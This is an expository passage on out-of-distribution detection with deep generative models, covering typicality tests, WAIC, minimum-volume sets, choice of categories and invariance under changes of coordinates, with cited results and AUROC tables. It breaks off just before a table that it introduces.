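Nalisnick and colleagues prove that with large enough batches their test detects any foreign source unless that source's typical set lies inside the model's. The test computes the difference between a batch's average negative log likelihood and the model's entropy. If the foreign source's average negative log likelihood equals that entropy, the difference goes to zero as the batch grows, so a larger batch doesn't help.

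The entropy-based test failed for PixelCNN on NotMNIST because the log likelihoods of NotMNIST and Fashion-MNIST overlapped almost perfectly. The model could still distinguish letters from clothing. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, used how the log likelihood would change if each pixel were altered, rather than the log likelihood itself. It flagged 36% of NotMNIST pairs and every batch of 10 or 25, but it is slower and needs access to training data when it runs.

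CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, was another hard case. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the entropy-based test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at $M = 150$. One simple explanation is that both datasets consist of small photographs from the same web collection, so the model gives them similar likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues instead found the result unsurprising because they took CIFAR-10 to be a subset of CIFAR-100, and their proof makes an exception for subsets. But the exception is for a foreign source inside the model's typical set, so CIFAR-100 would have to be the subset, and the two datasets have no classes in common.

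The most troubling case was a Glow model trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. When Nalisnick and colleagues gave it images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the histograms of log likelihood for all the datasets peaked at nearly the same value. The CIFAR images were on average even closer to the estimated entropy, $\hat H$, than new face photographs were. No threshold could reject the CIFAR images while accepting the faces. This can happen because $\hat H$ comes from training images, so another dataset's log likelihoods can fall between those of the training faces and the test faces.

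PixelCNN and the VAE showed less overlap on this pair. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the likelihoods of deep generative models have a fundamental limitation, apparently worse than the one they had reported in 2018. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) makes the same criticism, that the test cannot detect foreign data to which the flow gives a similar distribution of likelihoods. But Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), disagree that the limitation is fundamental. In their CelebA model, the latent term and the Jacobian term of CIFAR-10 images both looked foreign, and the difference disappeared only when the two were added.

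### The norm-based test on single images

Choi and colleagues scored one image at a time, which is harder than judging a batch. The table shows AUROC values for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Its last column is for WAIC, a score that combines several models.

| OOD images | Norm-based test | Low density | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.744 | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | 0.229 | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.123 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
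| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, upside down | 0.440 | 0.506 | 0.504 |

The norm-based test improved on density for SVHN but was far worse than guessing for CelebA and ImageNet. The AUROC of 0.123 for ImageNet means that CIFAR-10 images were usually farther from the sphere than ImageNet images. This is probably because Glow mapped its training images to codes inside the sphere, with an average norm between 42 and 54. Out-of-distribution images whose codes have larger norms can then be closer to the sphere, so the test rates them as more typical. Choi and colleagues called the observation "quite disturbing" because it suggested that the flow had not learned to fill the region from which it draws its samples.

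These results also conflict with those of Nalisnick and colleagues, whose version of the test flagged 87% of ImageNet pairs but only 9% of SVHN pairs. Using batches of two can't explain such a complete reversal of order. Both groups trained Glow on CIFAR-10, but with different code and training settings, and their models evidently placed the latent codes differently.

Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*, give some support to this explanation. They trained a Glow on CIFAR-10 images with small random shifts and mirror images added, and in-distribution norms now peaked near 55.4. On single images, the norm-based test reached an AUROC of 0.842 for a small version of ImageNet and 0.849 for CelebA, where Choi and colleagues had found 0.229. Its average over eleven kinds of OOD input was 0.795, compared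 with 0.708 for WAIC. The test had failed partly because the flow was a poor fit. One could also keep the flow and change the reference norm. *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes* recommends a two-sided test on the norm that doesn't assume the theoretical radius.

Even when the latent codes are in the right place, the norm reduces their 3,072 coordinates to one number. Osada and colleagues illustrate the lost information with the five-dimensional point $(\sqrt 5, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, which lies exactly on the sphere although it is an unusual sample from a Gaussian. They found a similar problem with adversarial images, which are photographs that an attacker has altered slightly to mislead a classifier. The test had an AUROC of 0.511 against one such attack. When they split the latent codes into parts with 2,688 and 384 coordinates, the norm of each part differed from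 its in-distribution value, but the deviations cancelled in the total.

### WAIC and the failure to replicate it

WAIC stands for the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, which comes from statistics. Choi and colleagues trained five copies of Glow from different random starting points and computed, for each image,

$$\text{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \text{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

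where the average and the variance run over the copies. A low score marks an image as OOD. The idea is that separately trained models should agree about familiar images and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so the variance term penalises an image whose high likelihood is an accident of one training run.

Choi and colleagues showed that WAIC is not a test of typicality. They fitted an ensemble of Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian and found that WAIC, like density, was highest at the origin, where practically no samples fall. They thought WAIC should not have detected SVHN, yet it separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 perfectly. They presented this as a puzzle and a reason to doubt that typicality fully explained the failures of density. They hypothesized that SVHN is so different from CIFAR-10 that its likelihoods depend heavily on a model's starting point and settings. Consistent with this, the norms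 of the latent codes varied more across their five models for SVHN than for CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result. With five copies of their own Glow, the WAIC scores of SVHN images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or were higher, so SVHN again appeared more familiar than CIFAR-10. They tested the two differences they knew of between the implementations, the training algorithm and the stopping rule, and found that neither mattered. Morningstar and colleagues, who include one of WAIC's original authors, also trained five models and got an AUROC of 0.143 on SVHN, slightly better than the 0.064 from plain density but far below 1.

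WAIC's formula gives a reason to expect unstable results. It subtracts a variance, in squared nats, from an average in nats, so the balance between them depends on the choice of units. In the 2018 experiments, the average log-likelihood of SVHN was 2,290 nats higher than that of CIFAR-10. If WAIC is computed in nats, the variance penalty cancels that difference when the copies' log-likelihoods for an SVHN image have a standard deviation of about 48 nats and those for a CIFAR-10 image do not vary. Over 3,072 dimensions, 48 nats is only about 0.02 bits per dimension. Small differences in how two laboratories train their models could therefore decide whether WAIC detects SVHN or ranks it as familiar. Neither replication isolated the cause, but on this evidence the AUROC of 1.000 should not count as a property of the method.

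### From batches to single inputs

The entropy-based test works best on larger batches because it averages log likelihoods. As the batch size $M$ grows, the gap between the average log likelihoods of two sources stays the same, while the random variation in a batch's average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt M$. If the log likelihoods of both sources are normally distributed with equal variance, a detection rate of 42% at $M = 2$, with 1% false positives, implies a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The same calculation gives a detection rate above 99% at $M = 10$, which agrees with the experiment, and about 18% for single images ($M = 1$).

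Testing in batches also requires the user to know that several inputs share a source, which the operator of an online service with anonymous users does not. If one house-number image arrives with nine CIFAR-10 images, it shifts the average by only a tenth as much as ten house-number images would. Out-of-distribution inputs can also cancel each other out, for instance if some have unusually high likelihoods and others unusually low ones. *Anomaly localization by modeling perceptual features* (2020) points out that when the test flags a batch, the score applies to the whole set and not to any one image in it.

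That work tries to judge a single image while still averaging, by treating the image's pixels as the batch. A model predicts each pixel, and the prediction errors serve as the independent draws. The score doesn't depend on where the errors occur, so a scratch across a product gets the same score as the same errors scattered at random. An inspector would see the scratch as a defect and the scattered errors as harmless noise.

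Morningstar and colleagues ran the entropy-based test on single images, and report that it performs noticeably worse as the batch size falls to one. For their Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.870 on SVHN. This figure isn't directly comparable to a detection rate of 18%, because the AUROC also counts thresholds at which the test would reject a large share of ordinary images.

On single inputs, the upper limit also has a price. Let $a$ be the AUROC of density thresholding, and assume again that both sources have bell curves of equal width, with the in-distribution curve centred on the entropy. Write $A$ and $B$ for the deviations of a random OOD input and a random in-distribution input from the entropy. The test ranks them correctly if $|A| > |B|$, which happens exactly when $A - B$ and $A + B$ have the same sign. Under these assumptions the two are independent, and each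 is positive with probability $a$. The AUROC of the two-sided test is therefore

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

A detector that was nearly always wrong becomes nearly always right, but one that was usually right gets somewhat worse. The table compares the formula with measurements by Morningstar and colleagues.

| OOD images | Low density, measured | Entropy-based, from the formula | Entropy-based, measured |
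|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.064 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.914 | 0.843 | 0.848 |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.794 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.501 | 0.548 |

The formula is nearly right for SVHN and CelebA. It underestimates detection performance on ImageNet, perhaps because ImageNet's log likelihoods are more spread out than CIFAR-10's, a difference that a two-sided test can detect. In the two middle rows, the upper limit made detection worse, and for CIFAR-100 neither rule was much better than guessing.

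Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often out-of-distribution inputs have unusually high densities. It was clearly worthwhile on the image pairs where density failed outright. For tabular data, *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* compared the typicality test with a plain likelihood test using the same flow models, and the typicality test did worse on every aggregate measure. The one exception among the datasets was "yeast", where the likelihood test had an AUROC below 0.5 and the typicality test improved on it by about 8%.

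## The choice of region, summary statistic and categories

Proponents of rejecting inputs with unusually high density usually start from the fact that nearly all the probability in a high-dimensional distribution lies in its typical set. Since a draw from the distribution almost never falls outside that set, they conclude that an input outside it is probably out-of-distribution.

The premises are true of the Gaussian and of long runs of coin tosses, but they are just as true of any other region that holds nearly all the probability. They guarantee a low false positive rate for any such region, but they don't determine the detection rate, which depends on where OOD inputs fall.

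### Many regions hold nearly all the probability

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that even a one-dimensional Gaussian has infinitely many regions with 95% of its probability. For example, the first population has a mean height of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, and a second has a mean of 162 cm and the same standard deviation. The table gives four regions that each hold 95% of the first population, and the share of the second population that would be flagged for falling outside each one.

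| Heights accepted | First population flagged | Second population flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 161.3 to 188.7 cm | 5% | 46% |
| Above 163.5 cm | 5% | 58% |
| Below 186.5 cm | 5% | 0.02% |
| All except 174.6 to 175.4 cm | 5% | 0.9% |

The last rule's false positive rate is as good as the others', although flagging people for being almost exactly average seems absurd. Someone who knew that the second population was shorter would choose the second rule, but they could not learn of this difference from measurements of the first population alone.

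Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection against the typical set, using a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, which is $3^{25}$, or about $8.5 \times 10^{11}$, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails. But there are about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ sequences with 75 heads, so about 9% of runs have exactly that number, while only about one run in three trillion is all heads. With a margin of 0.16 bits per toss, the typical set consists of the sequences with 65 to 85 heads. It holds over 98% of the probability and excludes the all-heads sequence.

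Replacing one member of the typical set, the sequence of 75 heads followed by 25 tails, with the all-heads sequence gives a new set of the same size and slightly higher total probability. A detector based on the new set would accept all heads and flag the removed sequence. The argument from high probability and small size supports both sets equally, so Zhang and colleagues call the preference for the typical set arbitrary. The typical set is special only because its members have nearly equal probabilities, and they see nothing in the purpose of OOD detection that requires this.

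Nearly equal probabilities are useful in information theory because they make the members of a typical set easy to count. Nalisnick and colleagues mention the central role of typical sets in compression, where a short label for each member is enough to encode almost every message. Even in compression, the typical set is mainly a convenience, since the smallest set with the required probability would need no more labels.

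The typical set excludes the all-heads sequence, which matches common sense, since anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would suspect a two-headed coin. But most people would also be suspicious of the sequence that Zhang and colleagues removed. After 75 heads in a row and then 25 tails in a row, they would suspect that someone had switched the coin. The typical set includes this sequence because a sequence's probability depends only on the number of heads and not on their order. A test that counted runs, meaning unbroken stretches of the same face, would flag both sequences. The first has one run and the second has two, while 100 ordinary tosses of this coin have about 38 on average.

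### The smallest region

One possible way to choose the region is to take the smallest one with the required probability. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) defines a minimum-volume set as a region with the least volume of any region with probability at least $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, observations outside the set count as abnormal. Under the paper's assumptions, there is only one such set, ignoring differences of zero volume.

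The smallest region with a given probability contains exactly the points where the density exceeds some threshold. If a region left out a patch of high density and included a patch of low density, swapping pieces of equal probability between the two would shrink the region, because the same probability takes up less volume where the density is higher. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) accordingly treats finding a density level set of given probability (here, all points above a density threshold) as equivalent to finding a minimum-volume set.

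For a standard Gaussian, the points above a density threshold form a ball around the origin. In 3,072 dimensions, the ball that holds 95% of the probability has a radius of 56.6. A typical set with the same probability is the shell between distances 54.0 and 56.8. The ball contains the whole interior that the shell leaves out, and yet its volume is more than 50,000 times smaller. The interior adds almost no volume, while the shell has to reach slightly further out to make up for the draws it loses at its inner edge. (Spread over 3,072 dimensions, the difference comes to less than 0.004 nats per dimension, so it doesn't contradict the result that the two kinds of set are of the same order in size.)

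So a preference for the smallest region leads back to the old threshold rule, which accepts the origin. Samples from the Gaussian don't help us choose between the ball and the shell either. Fewer than one draw in a trillion lands within a distance of 50 from the origin, so accepting or rejecting that region makes no measurable difference to a detector's false positive rate. The choice matters only for inputs from other sources, and it has to be based on some view of where those inputs fall.

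Even "smallest" depends on how one measures size. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, define these sets relative to a reference measure, which assigns a size to every region. Ordinary volume is one possible reference measure. Another would give the same size to all shells of equal thickness, whatever their radius. The density relative to this measure peaks near $\sqrt d$, and the smallest region with 95% of the probability is now a shell between about 54.0 and 56.8. The origin is outside it. (Changing the reference measure in this way has the same effect as writing the points in different coordinates.)

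For some purposes the shell is clearly the right region. *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020) explains its value for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an algorithm that explores a distribution by moving through it. In high dimensions the algorithm has to travel around the sphere, not through the centre. Someone who wants draws from the distribution can ignore the interior, because practically none come from there. An OOD detector, however, has to judge inputs that came from elsewhere, and some of them may well lie in the interior.

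The best reason for an upper limit on density is therefore the experimental finding that image models gave unusually high densities to some out-of-distribution datasets.

### The norm and the average

So far the regions have differed in which densities or distances they accept. One can also test the same input with a different summary statistic, and Li and colleagues show how much this can matter. A draw from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions has a norm close to $\sqrt d$. The average of its coordinates,

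$$\bar x = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i,$$

is close to 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. Both statistics concentrate for the same reason, the law of large numbers. Judged by its norm of 0, the origin is extremely atypical. Judged by its average, which is also 0, it is as typical as a point can be. Li and colleagues see no obvious reason to prefer the norm to other features of the data.

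They also write that a point on the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ looks highly atypical by its average. This is too broad, because a random point on the sphere has an average near 0, with the same standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, so it looks typical by both statistics. The two conflict only at special points, most clearly at the vector whose coordinates are all 1. Its squared norm is exactly $d$, so it lies on the sphere and its minus log density is exactly the entropy. Every typical set therefore contains it, however small the margin $\varepsilon$. But its average is 1, which in 3,072 dimensions is 55 standard deviations from 0, because the standard deviation of the average is 0.018.

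As an illustration, Nalisnick and colleagues used a Gaussian image model centred on an all-grey image. The typicality test rejects the all-grey image because it sits at the origin. If every pixel is made one standard deviation lighter, the test accepts the image as perfectly typical, even though it is still a single shade and the model would never generate it.

Statisticians have met the same problem in judging whether a sample fits a model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science*, compare two samples under a normal model with unit variance. One has an average of 0, and the other consists entirely of zeros. The likelihood function for the unknown mean depends on the data only through the average, so both samples give the same estimate, although the second looks nothing like draws from a normal distribution. Treated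 as a single point, the second sample is the origin of the high-dimensional Gaussian.

Jiang and colleagues propose measuring typicality with a goodness-of-fit test, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which converts each value into the share of the model's distribution below it. If the values are drawn from the model, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test measures the largest departure from an even spread. For certain Gaussian models, they suggest a simpler test on the sum of squared residuals, which amounts to testing the norm. The table applies three statistics to points in 3,072 dimensions.

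| Point | Norm | Average | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary draw | 55.4 ± 0.7 | 0 ± 0.018 | about 0.02 |
| The origin | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| All coordinates 1 | 55.4 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Coordinates alternating between 1 and −1 | 55.4 | 0 | 0.34 |
| An ordinary draw, sorted in ascending order | 55.4 ± 0.7 | 0 ± 0.018 | about 0.02 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance flags all three artificial points but not the sorted draw. The norm and the average also fail to flag the sorted draw, because none of these statistics depends on the order of the coordinates. If the coordinates were pixels, the sorted draw would be a smooth gradient from dark to light, while a genuine draw would look like static. A statistic that compared neighbouring coordinates would distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues test for this kind of structure by mapping each input to a sequence that should be white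 noise and flagging inputs whose sequence is not. Bomatter and colleagues also apply a goodness-of-fit test, to the noise that a flow assigns to each input.

No input is typical by every possible statistic, so requiring this would be too strict. For any draw $x^*$ from the Gaussian, one can choose as the statistic a point's distance along the direction of $x^*$. This statistic has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for a fresh draw, but it is about 55 for $x^*$ itself. Every ordinary draw is as extreme by its own statistic as the all-ones vector is by the average. Jiang and colleagues make the related point in a footnote that every possible dataset has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so in a strict sense all data are atypical. They add that one can develop meaningful notions of typicality "with a little creativity".

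Unlike the statistic built on $x^*$, the average can be chosen before the user sees the input. Choosing in advance prevents the user from finding something odd about every input after the fact, but it leaves a great many statistics to choose from. Li and colleagues concede that the formal definition of the typical set gives a reason to use the norm for a Gaussian, since the log density depends only on the norm. They object that this only moves the choice to the density, which depends on the coordinates.

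### Different inputs with the same log density

The log density of an input is itself a summary statistic. It reduces 3,072 numbers to one, so a test on the log density cannot distinguish between points on the same level set (points with the same density). For the Gaussian, the level sets are spheres, so no such test can distinguish the all-ones vector from an ordinary draw of the same norm.

Zhang and colleagues use this to construct two sources of OOD inputs that any such test must miss. Their in-distribution $P$ is the standard Gaussian in two dimensions. They produce inputs from the first source, $Q$, by drawing points from $P$ and flipping the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, so all the inputs lie in the upper right and lower left quadrants. They produce inputs from the second source, $R$, by drawing points from $P$ and moving each one to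 the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the origin the same.

Neither operation changes the distance from the origin, so neither changes the density under $P$. The log densities of inputs from $P$, $Q$ and $R$ therefore have the same distribution. At every threshold, a test on the log density flags the same share of each, so its AUROC is 0.5 even though it uses the true density. But both sources are easy to detect with other statistics. All inputs from $R$ lie on a single line, and inputs from $P$ almost surely do not, so a test for equal coordinates has an AUROC of 1. For $Q$, a test for coordinates of the same sign has an AUROC of 0.75, which is the best possible.

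The same thing works with the coin. If someone tosses it 100 times and reports all the heads first and then all the tails, only 101 different reports are possible, and nobody would mistake them for tosses in their original order. But each sorted report has the same number of heads as the original tosses, and so the same probability under the coin model. The typicality test therefore accepts sorted reports as often as unsorted ones. Larger batches don't help, because the average over a batch has the same distribution whether or not the reports are sorted.

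Proposition 1 in Zhang and colleagues' paper generalises this to any statistic $\phi$ that does not determine the input, meaning that inputs with the same value of $\phi$ still vary with positive probability. For any such statistic, even one computed with perfect knowledge of $P$, there are other distributions $Q$ under which $\phi$ has the same distribution as under $P$. The detection rate for inputs from $Q$ then equals the false positive rate at every threshold, which is no better than guessing.

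The proof builds such a $Q$ in two stages. It keeps the distribution of $\phi$ as it is under $P$, and changes how the inputs are distributed among those that share a value of $\phi$. For each value where there is room to do so, choose a set $A$ that contains some but not all of the conditional probability, pick a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and let

$$q(x \mid \phi) = \frac{1}{C}\begin{cases}\lambda\, p(x \mid \phi) & \text{if } x \in A\\ p(x \mid \phi) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

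where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Inputs in $A$ are now rarer than under $P$, so $Q$ is a different distribution. But a rule that looks only at $\phi$ rejects the same share of both:

$$P_{x\sim Q}(\phi(x)\text{ rejected}) = P_{x\sim P}(\phi(x)\text{ rejected})$$

The proposition concerns what a detector can guarantee, not how often such sources occur. Real out-of-distribution images may rarely match a distribution of log densities by chance, but some come close. PixelCNN gave letters almost the same log likelihoods as the clothing it had trained on, and Glow did much the same for photographs of objects and celebrity faces. The result also applies to many methods besides typicality tests. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* observes that likelihood ratios, WAIC and corrections for image complexity all rest on one or a few numbers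 derived from likelihoods. Adding statistics can reduce what these methods miss, but Zhang and colleagues' construction works on any set of statistics that leaves some inputs indistinguishable.

Their paper does not prove its claim that the entropy-based test is no better than chance whenever a test on log probability is no better than chance. They argue that the entropy is a constant that only shifts and scales the scores. But the test uses the absolute difference between an input's negative log probability and the entropy, so inputs equally far above and below the entropy get the same score. The test does fail for $Q$ and $R$, because the log densities have the same distribution as under $P$, and so does any function of them. An AUROC of 0.5 for density thresholding would not be enough to imply that the entropy-based test fails.

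The Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions provides a counterexample. Suppose half the OOD inputs lie at a distance of 50 from the origin and half at a distance of 60. The nearer half have log densities about 286 nats above the average for ordinary draws, and the farther half about 264 nats below it, while the standard deviation among ordinary draws is 39 nats. Density thresholding ranks the farther half as more suspicious than nearly all ordinary draws and the nearer half as less suspicious, so its AUROC is 0.5. The entropy-based test detects practically all the OOD inputs.

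The folding can also lose information. Suppose in-distribution log densities are spread symmetrically around their average, and the log densities of OOD inputs are distributed like the lower half of that spread. Distances from the average then have the same distribution for both sources, so the entropy-based test does no better than chance, while density thresholding has an AUROC of 0.75.

### Breeds and species

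Treating different inputs as the same can also be useful. Li and colleagues note that every new input differs from everything in the training data, and that a user detecting OOD inputs cares about only some of the differences. They recommend modelling a coarse-grained representation $h(x)$ that keeps the attributes needed to separate in-distribution from OOD inputs, and ideally nothing else.

Their example is a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, each dog breed has a probability of 0.0005 and each cat breed a probability of 0.05. A detector that scores animals by the probability of their breed will rate any dog as 100 times more suspicious than any cat, which is useless for detecting horses or furniture.

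Typicality doesn't solve this problem. The minus log probability of an animal's breed is 7.6 nats for every dog and 3.0 nats for every cat. The entropy is the average of the two, 5.3 nats, so every breed's value differs from it by 2.3 nats. If the margin is smaller than that, the typical set for a single animal is empty and the test flags every dog and cat in the dataset, while a larger margin makes it accept them all.

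If we group the same animals by species, each species has a probability of one half and a negative log probability of 0.69 nats, which is also the entropy. Every animal is therefore typical, however small the margin.

| Categories | Dog | Cat | Entropy | Typical with a margin of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds | 7.6 nats | 3.0 nats | 5.3 nats | No animals |
| Species | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | All animals |

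Testing a batch by breed removes part of the difficulty, because the average over many animals approaches 5.3 nats. But a batch of half poodles and half Siamese cats also averages 5.3 nats, so it passes at any size, even though a large ordinary batch would contain hundreds of breeds. The test responds only to the balance between dogs and cats, because all dog breeds have the same probability and so do all cat breeds.

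The choice of categories also determines what should count as out-of-distribution (OOD). A dog of a breed missing from the training data is OOD if the categories are breeds, but not if they are species. Two people who choose different categories can therefore disagree about the dog without either being wrong about the probabilities. Li and colleagues conclude that the right representation depends on the dataset and on what the user means by OOD, and that it may be hard to specify even when the user knows what they mean. Categories can be too narrow or too broad. If the only category is "animal", for example, a horse is accepted as in-distribution along with the dogs and cats.

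Two of their experiments suggest that modelling data in finer detail can make detection worse. In one, they trained normalizing flows of various sizes on celebrity faces and used the likelihoods to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the worst likelihoods on new faces were poor detectors, but past a certain point, AUROC fell as likelihood improved. In the other, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to a classifier's features for ImageNet photographs, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with a much cruder one. The likelihood of new ImageNet photographs fell, while the detection of images from unfamiliar classes steadily improved. The results fit the argument for coarse-graining, but the evidence is indirect because neither experiment compared fine categories with coarse ones.

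### Bins, colours and tokens

Le Lan and Dinh give an example much like Li and colleagues', an image generated pixel by pixel. Nearly all its pixels are black or almost black, spread evenly over 10 values in each of the three colour channels, or 1,000 different colours. About one pixel in 1,000 is a single shade of white, and one in 10,000 is a single shade of dark grey. To a viewer, the white pixels are the obvious anomalies. But that white has about the same probability as any one of the 1,000 blacks, so density thresholding and the single-input typicality test both accept it. They flag only the dark grey, which a viewer would hardly notice. If the colours were grouped into "black", "grey" and "white", white would be about 1,000 times rarer than black.

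Ordinary image formats involve a choice of the same kind. Digital images usually record 256 levels for each colour value. Merging neighbouring levels in pairs would barely change how a photograph looks, but it would treat $2^{3072}$ different 32×32 colour images as one. This would raise an image's log-probability by about 1 bit per value if the last bit of each value is close to random, and by almost nothing if the model can already predict that bit. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow was 1.075 bits per dimension. In principle, this rounding could remove most of a gap that size or nearly double it, depending on which dataset's last bits are less predictable.

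For text, Le Lan and Dinh list several decisions that affect probabilities in this way, including how to divide text into tokens (the units a language model predicts), whether to merge inflected forms such as "run" and "running", and even which language to use. Tokenization especially affects a test that averages over a sequence. Suppose two sentences each have a total negative log probability of 60 nats, and the tokenizer splits one into 20 tokens and the other into 30, so they average 3 and 2 nats per token. If the entropy is 3 nats per token and the margin is half a nat, the first sentence passes and the second fails, although the model assigns them the same probability. A tokenizer with a different vocabulary could reverse the result.

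Once the categories are fixed, the probability of each one stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates, as long as the categories still contain the same inputs. Le Lan and Dinh therefore think that methods based on probability mass make their assumptions more explicit, because the user has to choose the categories deliberately. A density model of continuous data requires no explicit choice of categories, but its densities depend on the coordinates used to represent the data.

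## How a change of coordinates alters density and typicality

Density is probability per unit volume, so it changes whenever new coordinates stretch some regions and squeeze others. Suppose a factory makes square plates whose sides are equally likely to have any length from 1 to 3 cm. If it records lengths, every plate has the same density, and the threshold rule cannot distinguish between them. If it records areas, density falls as the plates get larger, so the rule flags the largest. If it records how many plates fit side by side in a metre, the rule flags the smallest, even though the plates and their probabilities are the same in all three records.

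### The invariance principle

Le Lan and Dinh propose as a principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detection method should give the same result after any continuous, invertible transformation of the inputs.

Le Lan and Dinh argue by analogy with classification. An image is only one way to record an object, and it depends on the lighting, lens and sensor. Researchers have trained classifiers on bitmaps, JPEG data, features from other networks and even encrypted images, all with the same labels. If $c^*$ is the perfect classifier for $x$, then $c^* \circ f^{-1}$ is the perfect classifier for $f(x)$. A convenient representation helps when data are scarce, but with unlimited data the advantage should disappear. Le Lan and Dinh hold that being an anomaly, like having a class label, is a property of the object, so an invertible change of representation should not affect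 it.

In *Invariant Procedures for Model Checking, Checking for Prior-Data Conflict and Bayesian Inference*, Jang and Evans (2010) call a statistical theory invariant if two statisticians who use it independently, with effectively the same ingredients, get the same results.

The principle that coordinates should make no difference is hard to dispute for a change of units, but the analogy with classification is imperfect. A classifier learns from labels that stay attached to the examples in the new coordinates, while an unsupervised detector has no labels. Someone who chooses coordinates in which similar objects lie close together has supplied some information about what should count as out-of-distribution, and encrypting the inputs would make that information unusable. So one can reasonably let the result depend on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh would reply that users of density-based detectors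 rarely justify their choice of representation.

A user can easily keep the verdict from depending on an input's format by converting every input to one set of coordinates and computing the density there. But the user still needs a reason for choosing those coordinates, and that reason can't come from the density.

### What happens to the typicality statistic

Let $y = f(x)$ be the same input in new coordinates, and let $J(x)$ be the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant of $f$ at $x$. The change-of-variables formula gives

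$$-\log p_Y(y) = -\log p_X(x) + \log J(x)$$

The entropy is the average of the left side over draws, so it changes by the average of the extra term:

$$H_Y = H_X + \mathbb{E}[\log J(X)]$$

Write $T_X(x) = -\log p_X(x) - H_X$ for the signed gap that the entropy-based test measures, and $T_Y$ for the same gap in the new coordinates. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$T_Y(f(x)) = T_X(x) + \Big(\log J(x) - \mathbb{E}[\log J(X)]\Big)$$

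Comparing an input with the entropy therefore corrects for the change of volume only on average. If the determinant is the same everywhere, the bracket is zero and the test gives the same verdicts as before. This covers rotations, changes of units, and rescaling pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1. If the determinant varies, the verdicts can change. (They don't have to. A map that added exactly $-2T_X$ would reverse the sign of every gap and leave its size alone, so the two-sided test would be unaffected while the density ranking was turned upside down.)

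Larger batches do not remove the problem. The bracketed term averages out to zero for in-distribution inputs, so the false positive rate can still be kept low. For inputs from another distribution, it converges to the difference between that distribution's average log determinant and the in-distribution average. The change of coordinates can therefore create a gap between the two distributions or cancel an existing one.

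### Taking exponentials

Take 3,072 independent standard Gaussian coordinates and replace each $x_i$ with $y_i = e^{x_i}$. Analysts make the reverse change whenever they take logarithms of incomes, prices or chemical concentrations. The derivative of $e^{x_i}$ is $e^{x_i}$, so the log determinant is simply the sum of the coordinates, and its average is zero. The signed gap goes from

$$T_X = \frac{\|x\|^2 - d}{2} \qquad\text{to}\qquad T_Y = \frac{\|x\|^2 - d}{2} + \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i$$

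The standard deviation among ordinary draws rises from 39 nats to $\sqrt{3d/2}$, or about 68 nats. The table gives the gaps of several points in units of these standard deviations. A negative gap means the density is unusually high.

| Point, in the original coordinates | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate 1 | 0 | +45 |
| Every coordinate 0.414 | −32 | 0 |
| The origin | −39 | −23 |
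| Every coordinate −1 | 0 | −45 |
| Coordinates alternating between 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the new coordinates, the all-ones vector goes from perfectly typical to about 45 standard deviations from typical, while the vector with every entry equal to $\sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414$ goes from atypical to perfectly typical. The vector of minus ones, which was also perfectly typical, becomes the densest point.

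Completing the square shows where the typical set has gone:

$$T_Y = \frac{\|x + \mathbf{1}\|^2 - 2d}{2}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the all-ones vector. Seen in the original coordinates, the old typical set is a shell of radius 55.4 around the origin, and the new one is a shell of radius 78.4 around the vector of minus ones. Nearly every draw lies in both shells.

The difference can determine which foreign sources a detector finds. Consider two sources whose independent Gaussian coordinates have a mean of 0.1 instead of 0, the first with a variance of 0.99 and the second with a variance of 0.79. The table gives the AUROC of the entropy-based test on single inputs. Both columns assume perfect knowledge of the in-distribution density.

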